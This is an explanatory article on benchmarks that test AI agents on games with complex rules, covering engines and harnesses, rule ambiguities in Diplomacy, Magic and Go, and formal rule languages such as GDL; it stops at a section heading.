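# Benchmarks that test AI agents on games with complex rules: ambiguity, edge cases and what the scores mean

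## What a game benchmark is made of

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare AI systems by their scores. In a game benchmark, the system plays a game from start to finish, alone or against opponents, and its result becomes the score. The player is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an *agent* when software lets it take a series of actions and see the effect of each.

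Many of these benchmarks use modern board and card games whose rulebooks are written for human players and can fill dozens of pages. When the rules don't clearly cover a case, players can talk it over and keep playing, but benchmark designers have to settle it in code, and their decisions can raise or lower the scores.

### One turn of a card game

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and returns text, so it needs two pieces of software to play a game. The *engine* stores the state of the game, determines which moves are legal and applies their effects. The *harness* presents the game to the model, passes the model's moves to the engine, and gives the model memory and tools.

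Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025), in *Game Reasoning Arena*, describe a framework of this kind and print the text that a model sees in Kuhn poker. This is poker cut down to three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the higher card wins unless someone folds. One turn goes like this:

1. The engine holds the state: the model's jack, the opponent's hidden card, a pot of two chips, and a betting history of one check (the opponent declined to bet).
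2. The harness turns this into text and leaves out the opponent's card. The text gives the model its own card, the history, the pot and two legal moves, "0" to check and "1" to bet. It asks for reasoning first and then for a move, in a fixed format that a program can read.
3. The model replies. Suppose it reasons that a jack loses any comparison of hands, so that its only hope of the pot is to bet and have the opponent fold. It answers "1".
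4. The harness picks the number out of the reply. The engine checks that the move is legal, adds the model's chip to the pot and gives the opponent the turn.
5. When the betting ends, the engine works out who has won and assigns each player a reward. The framework plays many such games and averages the rewards.

Larger games repeat the same loop many more times. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for ten Eurogames, German-style strategy games such as *Splendor* and *Carcassonne*. The engine gives each player only the information that player may see, plus a list of labels for the legal actions, and the model replies with one label. The median match took 54 decisions in *7 Wonders* and 473 in *Ark Nova*. A player's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by the research group Epoch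 AI, uses a card game of wilderness exploration and scores the number of objectives reached out of 21.

The harness can change the result a great deal. Zhang and colleagues ran one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, on *Splendor* under two harnesses, with the same setups, seats and opponents. It finished ahead of 33.3% of its opponents under OpenCode and 91.7% under Qwen Code. The comparison used six matched scenarios. All six favored Qwen Code, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the other comparisons in the experiment (p = 0.125). A smaller model from the same family gained only 8.3 points from the same switch. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a score measures a model and a harness together.

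### Four things that people call "the rules"

A complaint that an agent "doesn't know the rules" can mean several things, because the phrase covers four different objects.

One part of a game benchmark is the rulebook. Rulebooks come in editions, so Zhang and colleagues had to record which one they used for every game in their set, such as the 2020 second edition of *7 Wonders* and version 1.2 of the *Ark Nova* rules with the second version of its FAQ. They also note where they changed the rules. Their *Harmonies* leaves out the nature spirits, and their *Century: Spice Road* makes the players' hands of merchant cards public.

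A game's rules also include material that appears after printing. A *ruling* is a decision on how the rules apply to a situation the rulebook leaves unclear, and *errata* are corrections from the publisher. In the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*, the official text of a card is its entry in a database named Oracle, even if the printed card differs. According to Magic Judges, a site for tournament referees, the Portuguese printing of one card would do nothing without this principle. The head judge of a tournament may overrule the database when it contains an error, and one did so at the 1999 French national championship. Each new set of cards also brings changes to both the rules document and the wording of existing cards, according to Magic Judges' *An Unofficial Innistrad Remastered Update Bulletin* (2025).

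The engine's code is a third version of the rules, and it produces the score. In *Build, Don't Play*, Ma and Wang (2026) had AI agents write an engine for *Hearthstone Battlegrounds*, an online game with 978 cards, heroes and other objects. The project recorded 220 decisions about how the game's rules work, and a human ruled on mechanics that the game's data left ambiguous. Play on the real servers still led to 46 fixes to rules and card data.

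The last part is what the agent is told, which is often shorter than any of these. Agents in EBR-bench start with a compressed rulebook and can open the full one, a glossary, and a guide to the differences between the printed and digital versions of the game. A summary can also differ slightly from the official rules. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026), a *Magic* benchmark, the summary of the benchmark's rules lets players swap a bad opening hand at most three times, while the official rules let them continue until there would be no cards left to keep.

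An invented card, Ferry, shows how all four can differ from one another. Its text is "Draw two cards", and under the rulebook a player may never hold more than five. A player with five cards plays Ferry, which leaves four, and starts to draw.

| Version of the rules | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | "Draw two cards" and "never more than five" | Unclear: five cards or six |
| Publisher's later ruling | Draw both, then discard down to five | The best five of six |
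| Engine's code | Stop drawing when the hand reaches five | Five; the second card stays on the deck |
| Agent's instructions | "Ferry: draw two cards", with no mention of a limit | The agent expects six |

Some games have a principle for resolving such conflicts. According to Archon Arcana's *Golden Rule*, a *KeyForge* card's text overrides the rulebook, and an official correction to the card replaces that text. By that principle, the Ferry player would hold six cards, at least until the publisher issued a ruling. The engine deals only one card regardless.

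An agent that has planned its next two moves around both cards would get only one, so its plan would fail and it would score badly. An agent that had learned the publisher's ruling from its training data would do little better, because it would expect to see two cards and keep the better one. Nobody could tell either case from poor planning by the score alone. Players in a games club would settle the question with the publisher's ruling, but in a benchmark the code's version of the rule applies by default, even when it is wrong.

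### Why evaluators choose complex games anyway

These games appeal to benchmark designers partly because a player has to plan many turns ahead, keep track of a state that changes with every move, and combine rules from different parts of the rulebook. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives an example from *Earthborne Rangers*. Damage in that game, called "fatigue", removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore represents the player's health, remaining time and resources, and a careless fight reduces all three. Epoch AI wanted to test whether models learn from practice, so it looked for a game that was long, obscure and almost entirely text. An experienced person takes two to four hours to finish a playthrough, meaning one complete play of the part that is scored.

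Games are also attractive as benchmarks because they are easy to grade. A program can compute the winner or points total of a finished game, whereas an essay needs a judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that strategy board games have explicit rules, states that a program can execute, and outcomes that anyone can verify. But the rules are fully explicit only in the game engine. The rulebook leaves some things unclear, and someone has to settle them before a program can score a game.

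The two attractions are also in tension. Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, observe that the usual game environment provides a clean description of the state, blocks illegal moves and advances the game automatically. This makes grading easy, but it also removes some of the difficulty that made the game an interesting test. A model that picks from a list of legal moves need not know why they are legal. Peper and colleagues instead gave models pictures of a table in mid-game, with questions to answer from the rulebook. The same board game can thus test quite different abilities, depending on how much of it the software handles.

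### Many rules or many positions

Peper and colleagues also counted the separate rule clauses in the five games they used, which gives a rough measure of how complex the rules are. The difficulty ratings come from players and run from 1 to 5.

| Game | Pages of rules | Rule clauses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kingdomino* | 4 | 35 | 1.2 |
| *Carcassonne* | 8 | 39 | 1.9 |
| *Catan* | 16 | 44 | 2.3 |
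| *Res Arcana* | 12 | 112 | 2.6 |
| *Pax Renaissance* | 44 | 247 | 4.6 |

Page counts are slightly misleading, since *Res Arcana* has a shorter rulebook than *Catan* but more than twice as many clauses. Clause counts, however, understate the difficulty, because clauses affect one another. A set of *n* clauses contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 595 pairs for *Kingdomino* and 30,381 for *Pax Renaissance*, or about fifty times as many pairs from seven times as many clauses. The 978 objects in *Battlegrounds* form 477,753 pairs. Most pairs never interact, but an engine developer has to check them to find out which do, and three or more objects can also interact.

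Exceptions add to this, and card games create them by design. *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"* (2026) describes how new *Magic* cards can introduce mechanics, modify existing rules, or combine with old cards in ways that change what the old cards are good for. The game's official rules document had reached 299 pages by April 2025, according to MTG Wiki's *Portal:Rules*, not counting the text of the cards. Occasionally two of these texts combine to create an *edge case*, a rare situation in which the rules have a gap, conflict, or give a result nobody intended.

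A game can have few rules but a large number of positions. The standard example is Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, lists just three rules of play: players take turns placing a stone or passing, surrounded stones come off the board, and a rule known as ko prevents repeated positions. Yet each of the 361 points on a full-sized board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements, about 1.74 × 10<sup>172</sup> according to MathWorld. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the size of Go's state space at about 10<sup>170</sup>, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and 5,478 for tic-tac-toe.

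Those figures describe how much there is to search. They have little to do with how hard it is to work out what a single move does. After ten minutes, a beginner can see what a move in Go does, whereas Ma and Wang's engine for *Battlegrounds* runs to 63,000 lines of code. Playing Go brilliantly is evidence that a program can search and judge positions, but almost no evidence that it can read a rulebook.

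Even Go, which has three rules, has needed at least one hard decision about one of them, the ko rule. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) describes the problem. Japanese rules forbid a player to recapture immediately, but longer cycles remain possible, and a game that enters one ends without a result. This occasionally happens in professional games. Chinese rules forbid any position to recur. Programmers often avoid the national rulebooks and use a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* recommends as short and precise.

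### Validity, contamination and saturation

*Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI removed one card from EBR-bench because it let players skip much of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to test. With that card in the game, a high score might have meant only that a model had found it.

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's content, or of advice on it, in a model's training data. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) cite studies that found 25–50% of evaluation datasets in training corpora, and they keep some of their own game's cards private for that reason. What counts as contamination depends on the test. For *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) picked games without published strategy guides or forums devoted to better play, but GPT-4 had already learned the rules of those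 games. This did not worry the researchers much, since they wanted to measure strategy, but it would ruin a test of whether a model can learn rules from a rulebook.

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's page for researcher Benjamin Ou, models that could barely beat the card game *Slay the Spire* months earlier were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, which leaves little room to rank them. At the hardest setting, they won at most 20%.

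## How rules written for people turn out ambiguous

Validity, contamination and saturation are scoring problems that arise even when a game's rules are settled. A long rulebook also contains some rules that were never settled. In the Ferry example, the card conflicted with the rulebook. A benchmark designer is likely to meet four other kinds of fault.

| Fault | What goes wrong | The same fault in a game with Ferry |
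|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | A rule covers the case, but its words have more than one meaning | The card reads "Draw some cards" |
| Silence | No rule covers the case | One card is left in the deck, and the rulebook has nothing on empty decks |
| Conflict | Two clear rules give different results, and neither has priority | "Draw two cards" meets "never more than five" |
| Undefined order | Several effects happen at once, and the result depends on which comes first | Two players play Ferry together with three cards left in a shared deck |
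| No end | Every step is clear, but the steps never stop | Another card forces a discard after every draw and a draw after every discard, and discards go back into the deck |

Each fault needs a different repair: clearer wording for a vague rule, a new rule for a case the rules don't cover, an order of priority for rules that conflict, an order for effects that happen at the same time, and a stopping rule for a procedure that could go on forever. People improvise these repairs at the table, often without noticing, so the faults can stay in print for decades.

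### Silence, conflict and vague wording in *Diplomacy*

*Diplomacy*, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959, is a good place to see this, because its players have argued about the rules in writing for most of its history. Up to seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War. The game has no dice. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and a referee, the gamemaster, works out the result. Four rules matter here:

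- Every unit has a strength of one, and a unit that stays put can add its strength to another unit's move. This is called support.
- A move succeeds only if it is stronger than the unit in its way and stronger than any rival move into the same space. In a tie, nobody enters.
- An attack on a supporting unit usually cuts its support, even if the attack gains no ground.
- A fleet at sea can convoy an army across the water. If an enemy dislodges the fleet (forces it out of its space), the convoy fails.

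The Alexandrian, a games website, counts five versions of the rulebook up to 2008. Several of the revisions were meant to fix faults in earlier ones.

The original rules of Diplomacy did not cover armies with two convoy routes. An army sailing from Tunis to Naples could cross either the Ionian or the Tyrrhenian Sea. If an enemy dislodged one of the two fleets, players could not tell from the rulebook whether the army still arrived. Under the 1971 edition, losing any route stopped the army. Hostile players could then offer a fleet of their own as an extra route, arrange for someone to dislodge it, and so stop an army that had never needed it. In 1982 the publisher reversed the rule, and an army now stops only if it loses every route.

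Two rules of Diplomacy conflict when a convoy fails for an army that could have moved by land. In *The Ultimate Tactical Ploy and Diplomatic Challange*, Berch describes a case in which France orders its army in Clyde to move to Edinburgh, which is adjacent and empty. England, uninvited, orders a fleet in the Norwegian Sea to convoy the army, and Russia dislodges that fleet. Under rule VII.1, an unopposed army moves into an adjacent province. Under rule XII.3, an army whose convoy has failed does not move. Both rules are clear, but the rulebook gives neither one priority. England benefits if the army stays in Clyde, because its dislodged fleet must retreat and can then go to Edinburgh.

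Rod Walker, who had helped revise the 1971 rulebook, denied there was any conflict and let the army move. Calhamer thought the game needed another rule. Berch preferred to keep the army in place and proposed a house rule that rule XII always prevails. He also advised players in this position to lobby the gamemaster.

The publisher added a rule in 1982, but it was vague. It required the gamemaster to choose between the land and sea routes according to the player's intent, "as shown by the totality of the orders". The Alexandrian asks what that phrase means and considers the rule worthless. A gamemaster can guess at intent, but a programmer has to decide in advance which orders count as evidence of which intent, without guidance from the rulebook.

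The 1999 edition replaced intent with a test that a program can apply. The army goes by sea if one of the convoying fleets belongs to its own player, or if the player wrote "via convoy" on the order. But the CD-ROM version of the game, released the same year, had no way to enter those words, so its manual used a different rule, under which the army arrives if either the land or the sea route works. If a player's own fleet is convoying an army to a neighboring province and an enemy dislodges the fleet, the army stays where it is under the printed rules but moves by land in the CD-ROM version.

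### Pandin's paradox

The rules of most games are procedures that players carry out step by step. Kruijswijk, in *The Math of Adjudication*, observes that the rules of *Diplomacy* are closer to equations. They list conditions the result has to meet but don't state which of the players' orders to resolve first. Usually exactly one result meets all the conditions, but in the position known as Pandin's paradox, none does.

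| Player | Orders |
|---|---|
| France | The army in Brest goes to London. The fleet in the English Channel convoys it. |
| England | The fleet in Wales attacks the Channel. The fleet in London supports the attack. |
| Germany | The fleet in Belgium attacks the Channel. The fleet in the North Sea supports the attack. |

Suppose first that the convoy succeeds:

1. The French army attacks London. It is too weak to take the city, but its attack cuts the London fleet's support.
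2. England's attack on the Channel drops from a strength of two to one.
3. Germany's attack still has a strength of two, which beats both the English attack and the French fleet.
4. Germany dislodges the French fleet, so the convoy fails.

Now suppose that the convoy fails:

1. The army never reaches London, and the London fleet's support stands.
2. England and Germany both attack the Channel with a strength of two. They tie, and neither enters.
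3. The French fleet stays in the Channel.
4. Nothing has stopped the convoy, so it succeeds.

The same argument can be written as algebra. Let *c* be 1 if the convoy succeeds and 0 if it fails. England's attack then has strength 2 − *c*, and Germany's has strength 2. Germany dislodges the French fleet exactly when 2 > 2 − *c*, which means *c* = 1. But the convoy succeeds only if nobody dislodges the fleet, so *c* = 1 − *c*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

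Without the German fleets, the position has two consistent results instead of none. If the convoy succeeds, it cuts London's support, and England's attack is too weak to stop it. If the convoy fails, the support stands, and England dislodges the French fleet. Berch finds such cases dull, since the gamemaster is right either way, and worries more about positions where every decision breaks a rule. Kruijswijk compares the two situations to *x*² = 4, which has two real solutions, and *x*² = −4, which has none.

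Rick Desper, a player whose letters appear in The Diplomatic Pouch's *About the Convoy Paradox Resolution*, argued that people create the paradox by treating events as timeless logical variables rather than as steps in a sequence. In his sequence, the battle at sea comes first and the army sails only once the route is safe, so London has already given its support by the time the army lands. Simon Szykman, another player, replied that the rulebook doesn't put any event or rule ahead of another. Desper's sequence removes the paradox, but a gamemaster who uses it is adding a rule.

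Players have proposed several such rules. Under "all hold", every unit involved in the paradox stays where it is. Szykman's rule changes fewer orders. In the wording Kruijswijk prefers in *Convoy Paradoxes*, the gamemaster treats only the convoying fleet as if it had been ordered to hold, and resolves all other orders normally. In Pandin's paradox, London's support then counts, England and Germany tie, and no unit moves. No unit moves under "all hold" either, but that is because nobody attacks.

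Once the German fleets are gone, England attacks with a strength of two under Szykman's rule and takes the Channel, while under "all hold" the French fleet keeps it. Kruijswijk sees this as a drawback of completely replacing the official rule with "all hold", because the official rule already gave England the Channel in this simple case. Supporters of "all hold" had only proposed adding it to the official rule.

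Two other rulings give different results in Pandin's paradox or in a slightly larger version of it. Under the 1982 rulebook, a convoyed army can't cut support for an action in waters containing a convoying fleet. The Alexandrian's revised rules let the convoy go through even though the fleet is dislodged, if the convoyed attack caused the dislodgement. The last column below adds a French fleet in Yorkshire that supports the attack on London.

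| Ruling | Pandin's paradox | With French support from Yorkshire |
|---|---|---|
| "All hold" | Nothing moves | Nothing moves |
| Szykman's rule | Nothing moves | Nothing moves |
| 1982 rule, if it overrides all others | Nothing moves | France takes London |
| The Alexandrian's rule | Germany takes the Channel | Germany takes the Channel and France takes London |

London is one of the supply centers that decide who wins, so the choice of ruling can change the score directly. In the larger version, the 1982 rule also lets the English fleet support the attack on the Channel even though France drives that fleet out of London. Players call this a ghost ship. Under another rule in the same book, a dislodged unit gives no support, and putting that rule first brings the paradox back.

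Szykman's rule has become the usual choice in practice. In The Diplomatic Pouch's poll, 216 of 298 voters chose it. Kruijswijk recommends it in the Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases, a list of positions and correct results for checking engines, and knows of no later engine that uses a different rule. In test code on Rust Digger that follows the list, every move fails in Pandin's paradox, with or without the support from Yorkshire.

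Even so, the first version of the rule had a flaw. Szykman had written that the gamemaster should treat the *army* as if it had been ordered to hold. But a unit ordered to hold can receive support in defense, and a unit ordered to move can't. France could therefore have used a paradox to protect Brest with support from Gascony that it wasn't entitled to. Several readers noticed, and Szykman changed the wording so that the fleet holds instead. The test cases haven't ended all disagreement either. The programmer of the engine on Rust Digger doesn't follow them on what counts as intent to use a convoy. The cases also have to change when the rulebook does. webDiplomacy, a site for playing the game online, describes a third version with cases rewritten to match a rule from 2023.

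A programmer can also introduce a sequence of events by accident. Kruijswijk describes armies in Kiel and Berlin that attack each other with equal strength, while weaker enemies attack each of them from behind. Under the rules, nobody moves. But some programs resolve one province completely before they look at the other, starting with one determined by how the orders are stored in memory. If they start with Kiel, a Russian army wrongly enters Berlin, and if they start with Berlin, an army from the Ruhr wrongly enters Kiel. Either result looks ordinary, so the players can't tell that it depended on which province the program resolved first.

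### Which text wins in *Magic: The Gathering*

Most of the disputes in *Diplomacy* concern a few rare positions. In *Magic*, cards contradict the rulebook all the time, so the game needs general priorities, which Magic Judges' *CR 101. The Magic Golden Rules* sets out:

- If a card contradicts the rulebook, the card wins, but only over the rule for that specific situation. The one exception is that a player may always concede.
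- If one effect allows or orders something and another effect forbids it, the prohibition wins.
- Players ignore any part of an instruction that is impossible to carry out.

A card called Moat reads "Creatures without flying can't attack." It overrides the rulebook's general permission to attack. If a second card allowed a creature without flying to attack, Moat would still prevent it.

Ferry shows that the outcome can depend on where a rule comes from. If the five-card limit is in the rulebook, the player ends up with six cards, as under *KeyForge*'s golden rule. But if the limit comes from another card, such as "Players can't hold more than five cards", the prohibition takes precedence, so the player draws one card and ignores the rest of the instruction. An engine therefore has to track each rule's source as well as its content.

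*Magic* also has a standard order for simultaneous choices, in which the player whose turn it is chooses first and the others follow in turn order. *Diplomacy* has no equivalent for conflicts between its rules, so the argument over ghost ships went on for a long time. In The Diplomatic Pouch, Rod Spade wanted the 1982 rule to override the rule on dislodged units because it was newer and more specific. Szykman answered that someone who buys the game today doesn't know which rule is newer. Both positions are reasonable, and a rule like the first one in *Magic*'s list would have settled the argument.

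### Loops, and a computer made of cards

Priorities don't guarantee that a game ends. Oblivion Ring is a *Magic* card that removes another card from play when it arrives and returns that card when it leaves. Suppose ring B has removed ring A, and a player adds ring C when B is the only card it can remove.

1. C removes B, so A comes back.
2. A has to remove C, so B comes back.
3. B has to remove A, so C comes back.
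4. C has to remove B, and the cycle starts again.

Cards in *Magic* can create a loop in which every step follows clearly from their text and no player can stop it. Under a special rule, a loop that consists only of mandatory actions ends the game in a draw. If a player could choose to stop the loop, that player instead names a number of repetitions, and everyone skips ahead to the result.

A program can catch the three rings by comparing each position with earlier ones, since the same position keeps coming back. But a sequence can also go on forever without repeating a position, for instance if a creature grows a little on every round. A person would often spot the pattern at once, but a famous theorem about computers shows that no program can spot all such patterns.

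A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time, and follows a fixed table of instructions on what to write and where to go next. With enough tape, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

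Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, showed how to build any Turing machine out of *Magic* cards. Creatures in play serve as the tape. A creature's type stands for a symbol, and its size shows how far it is from the head. When the creature at the head dies, other cards automatically put a new creature in play, and these effects serve as the table of instructions. The first player wins if and only if the machine stops. The decks are legal in tournaments, the construction doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards, and every move by both players is forced. So no program can always determine who will win, even when neither player has a real decision left to make.

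A follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), gives the players choices again. They take turns encoding numbers on the tape, and the machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) extends the result beyond *Magic* to a card game from Riot Games and cites a similar paper on the computer game *Civilization*.

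This means a benchmark can't have a referee program that recognizes every endless sequence and always declares a draw when it should, because on some boards that would require solving the halting problem. A referee can still apply the rules correctly one step at a time. The rules in Churchill and colleagues' construction are unambiguous, and an engine could carry out the steps for as long as it was left running. The proof also isn't evidence that ordinary games run into this problem, since the players would have to assemble the board on purpose.

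In practice, a designer can set a limit, such as a draw after 10,000 automatic steps. The limit is itself a ruling, because a combination of cards that would have won on step 10,001 now ends in a draw.

Pandin's paradox is much easier for a computer. Each of its six orders either succeeds or fails, which gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations. A program can try them all and report that none fits the rules. The hard part is deciding what should happen instead, which computation can't settle. Kruijswijk mentions that people sometimes bring up Gödel's incompleteness theorem in this context, but considers the comparison unnecessary.

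### Dead stones in Go

Go's rules are very short, but scoring usually depends on an agreement between the players. After both pass, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that the opponent could capture them whatever their owner did. They then remove these stones, usually without playing out the captures, and count the score.

Go's Japanese and Chinese rules settle disagreements over dead stones differently because they count different things. Under Japanese rules, players score the empty points they surround and the stones they capture. A player who fills in territory to prove that a stone is dead can lose points, so players settle disputes by working out what would happen if they played on. Under Chinese rules, a player's own stones on the board also count. Filling in territory therefore doesn't lose points, and the players can resume the game and make the capture.

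The Tromp-Taylor rules don't require players to agree on which stones are dead. Every stone still on the board at the end counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no stone of the other color. If Black surrounds an area of 21 points, made up of 20 connected empty points and one white stone that players would consider dead, neither player scores the empty points because they touch both colors.

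| Rules | Black's points from this area | White's points from this area |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 22 (21 points of territory and one captured stone) | 0 |
| Chinese | 21 | 0 |
| Tromp-Taylor, with the stone still there | 0 | 1 |

The margin differs by 22 points between the Chinese and Tromp-Taylor counts because Black left one stone uncaptured. Black can avoid this by capturing the stone before passing, but has to know that doing so is necessary.

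This difference was at the center of a dispute over KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Their first successful attack secured a small corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the attacking program then passed too, which ended the game. Under strict computer scoring, the scattered stones were alive and most of KataGo's territory didn't count, so the small corner was enough to win.

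Critics objected that the attack had exposed a mismatch over scoring rather than a weakness in play, since human players would have removed the scattered stones and given KataGo an overwhelming victory. But strict scoring is common in computer Go, and KataGo takes the scoring rules as an input, so it had the information it needed to keep playing. KataGo did lose under the stated rules, but the critics were right that those losses were poor evidence about its skill at Go as people play it.

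A later attack made the argument unnecessary. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it, and KataGo doesn't defend until it's too late. A capture that large wins under any of the scoring rules, so this attack is much stronger evidence of a weakness than the first. Wang and colleagues used it to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to win consistently without a computer's help.

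### How a ruling can reverse a ranking

The KataGo dispute was about a single program, but a benchmark usually compares several. A ruling that affects some agents more than others can change which one ranks first.

As an invented example, suppose two agents each play 100 games with the Ferry card. Agent A plays it with a full hand in 40 games, and Agent B does so in 10. In those games, either agent wins 80% of the time if the engine allows a sixth card. If the engine stops at five, the agent's plan fails and it wins only 30% of the time. Both agents win half of their other games.

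| Ruling in the engine | Agent A's wins | Agent B's wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sixth card is allowed | 32 + 30 = 62 | 8 + 45 = 53 | A, by 9 |
| The hand stops at five | 12 + 30 = 42 | 3 + 45 = 48 | B, by 6 |

The agents are the same in both rows. A meets the edge case in 30 more games out of every 100 than B does, and the ruling changes the chance of winning each of those games by 50 percentage points, so the lead changes by 30 × 0.50 = 15 games. In general, a ranking reverses when the lead is smaller than the difference in how often the two agents meet an edge case multiplied by the effect of the ruling. If both agents had met the edge case equally often, the ruling would have changed their scores by the same amount and the ranking would have stayed the same.

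Edge cases are often too rare for this to matter. If A had met this one in just one more game than B, the lead would have changed by half a game. Berch thought most of the *Diplomacy* paradoxes were so complicated that they would hardly ever occur unless players set out to harass the gamemaster. But he took conflicts between rules more seriously, because players can profit from setting them up, as England does with its uninvited convoy. A capable agent may also find such positions and make them more common.

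A fixed ruling is fair in the sense that all agents face the same one, and it lets other researchers repeat the test. It works best when the agents know the ruling. Suppose the engine stops at five cards and the designer tells both agents so in advance. If they then avoid playing Ferry with a full hand and win half of those games, as they do the others, each wins 50 out of 100. B's lead of six disappears because it came entirely from A's wrong guess about a rule that nobody had told it.

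Even a disclosed ruling can favor one agent. If a sixth card is allowed, A's preference for Ferry is good strategy and A may deserve to win, but if the limit is five, it's poor strategy. Each ruling produces a slightly different game, and an agent may be better than its opponent at one and worse at the other. A designer who has fixed and disclosed a ruling can fairly claim that A beats B at that version. To claim that A is the better player of the game as people know it, the designer needs either a ruling that experienced players would accept or a lead for A under both rulings.

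## Turning a rulebook into a working referee

Once a designer has decided what the rules should say, a program has to run them. The designer can write the rules in a formal language made for games, write the engine by hand in an ordinary programming language, or have a language model write it. The choice affects how much work the engine takes and what happens when the rulebook leaves something out.

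### A language made for rules

General game playing is a field of AI in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of a match and must play it without human help. Its standard format for rules is the Game Description Language (GDL), which dates from the field's first competition in 2005. Schiffel and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, stress that a GDL description requires no background knowledge, so it must contain everything a player needs. The description is a list of facts and if-then rules built around eight keywords.

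| Keyword | What it states |
|---|---|
| `role` | Who the players are |
| `init` | A fact about the starting position |
| `true` | A fact about the current position |
| `legal` | A move that a player may choose now |
| `does` | The move that a player has chosen |
| `next` | A fact about the position after the move |
| `terminal` | The game is over |
| `goal` | A player's points, from 0 to 100 |

Part of tic-tac-toe looks like this:

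```
role(x).   role(o).
init(turn(x)).
init(square(1, 1, blank)).     % and eight more like it

legal(P, mark(R, C)) :- true(square(R, C, blank)), true(turn(P)).
legal(x, wait) :- true(turn(o)).
legal(o, wait) :- true(turn(x)).

next(square(R, C, P)) :- does(P, mark(R, C)).
next(square(R, C, S)) :- true(square(R, C, S)), distinct(S, blank).
next(turn(o)) :- true(turn(x)).
next(turn(x)) :- true(turn(o)).

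terminal :- line(P).
goal(P, 100) :- line(P).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for any value. So the first `legal` rule lets player P mark the square in row R and column C if that square is blank and it is P's turn. All players move at once in GDL, so the other player needs a move called `wait` that does nothing. Further rules define a line, a full board and the points for a draw or a loss.

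To play a turn, the engine takes the facts about the current position, adds a `does` fact for each player's move, and works out which `next` facts follow. These describe the new position. If X marks the center, for example, the new position has an X in the center and O to move. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) points out that the order of the rules in the file doesn't affect the result.

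However, nothing carries over to the next position automatically. Strass (2026) warns in the university lecture *Game Description Language* that authors have to write rules for whatever stays the same. The second `next` rule above keeps a marked square marked. Without it, each mark would vanish after the opponent's reply, so nobody could get three in a row and every game would end in a draw after nine moves.

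Among other conditions, a valid GDL description may not define `true` or `does`, because those facts come from the position and the players, and no fact may depend on its own absence. A direct transcription of *Diplomacy* would break the second of these conditions, since in Pandin's paradox the convoy succeeds only if it fails. The author would have to add a ruling before the description would be valid.

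Other conditions concern the game as a whole:

- **Termination:** every match ends.
- **Playability:** every player has a legal move in every position until the end.
- **Weak winnability:** for each player, some sequence of moves by all the players leads to a win for that player.
- **Strong winnability:** at least one player can force a win. Competitions require this only of games for a single player.

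A program can check these conditions. In *Model Checking GDL through MOCHA*, Ruan, van der Hoek and Wooldridge translated tic-tac-toe from GDL into the input of a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds throughout a system. On a dual-core computer, checking playability took 0.4 seconds and checking termination took almost five minutes. As expected, the game passed weak winnability and failed strong winnability, since neither side can force a win. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the length of the game's description, so checking a card game this way would probably take much longer.

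The conditions catch some mistakes. The version with vanishing marks always ends and always offers a legal move, but it fails weak winnability. If the author instead forgets one of the two diagonals, the description passes every condition that tic-tac-toe passes, even though it defines a different game. These checks can show that a description defines a playable game, but not that it defines the game in the rulebook.

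The original GDL couldn't express chance or hidden information. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) added both with two keywords, in an extension called GDL-II. The keyword `random` names an extra player who deals cards or rolls dice by choosing among its legal moves with equal probability. A coin that lands heads a third of the time can be written as three moves for this player, two of which produce tails. The keyword `sees` defines what each player learns after a move, whereas in the original GDL everyone learns every move. The descriptions of ordinary chess and Kriegspiel, a variant in which players can't see each other's moves, differ only in two `sees` rules.

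This makes GDL-II good at exposing gaps in a rulebook that people hardly notice. For example, a rulebook may not say whether players can look through the discard pile. People at a table just look, or ask. In GDL-II the pile stays hidden unless the author writes a rule that reveals it, so the author has to decide whether players can see it. A later version by Thielscher, GDL-III, also covers games whose rules depend on what the players know.

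### Ludii and its defaults

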